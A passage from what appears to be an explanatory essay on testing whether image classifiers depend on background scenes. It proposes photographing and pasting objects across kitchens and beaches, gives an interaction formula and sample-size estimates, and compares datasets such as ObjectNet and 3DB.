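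They should also photograph each place without the kettle. They can then cut the kettle out of one kitchen and paste it into the empty pictures of the other kitchen and the beach. That fills all four cells of the design with the same object in the same places, and the interaction between editing and scene becomes measurable:

interaction = (pasted in kitchen − pasted on beach) − (photographed in kitchen − photographed on beach)

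Each term is the accuracy over many objects. If the result is close to zero, composites give a fair estimate of the scene's effect in real photographs. A positive result means composites exaggerate that effect.

The number of objects needed is manageable. Suppose, hypothetically, that moving from kitchen to beach changes the classifier's answer from right to wrong for 15% of objects and from wrong to right for 5%. Accuracy then drops by 10 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about ±8.5 points for 100 objects and about ±4 points for 400. Measuring the interaction would take more objects, because it is a difference between two drops.

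Each collection described here does part of what is needed to photograph the same object in the same pose in different places. Camera traps keep the viewpoint fixed but can't control the animal. *ObjectNet* assigns the room and the pose, but its procedure doesn't require the same object in the same pose in every room. The 3DB researchers photographed known objects in known poses, but only in one room. This design also can't cover cows or airplanes, which are hard to move between scenes. For household objects, *ObjectNet*'s phone app already provides most of what is needed, and it would only have to instruct each person to photograph one object in all four rooms before moving on to the next.
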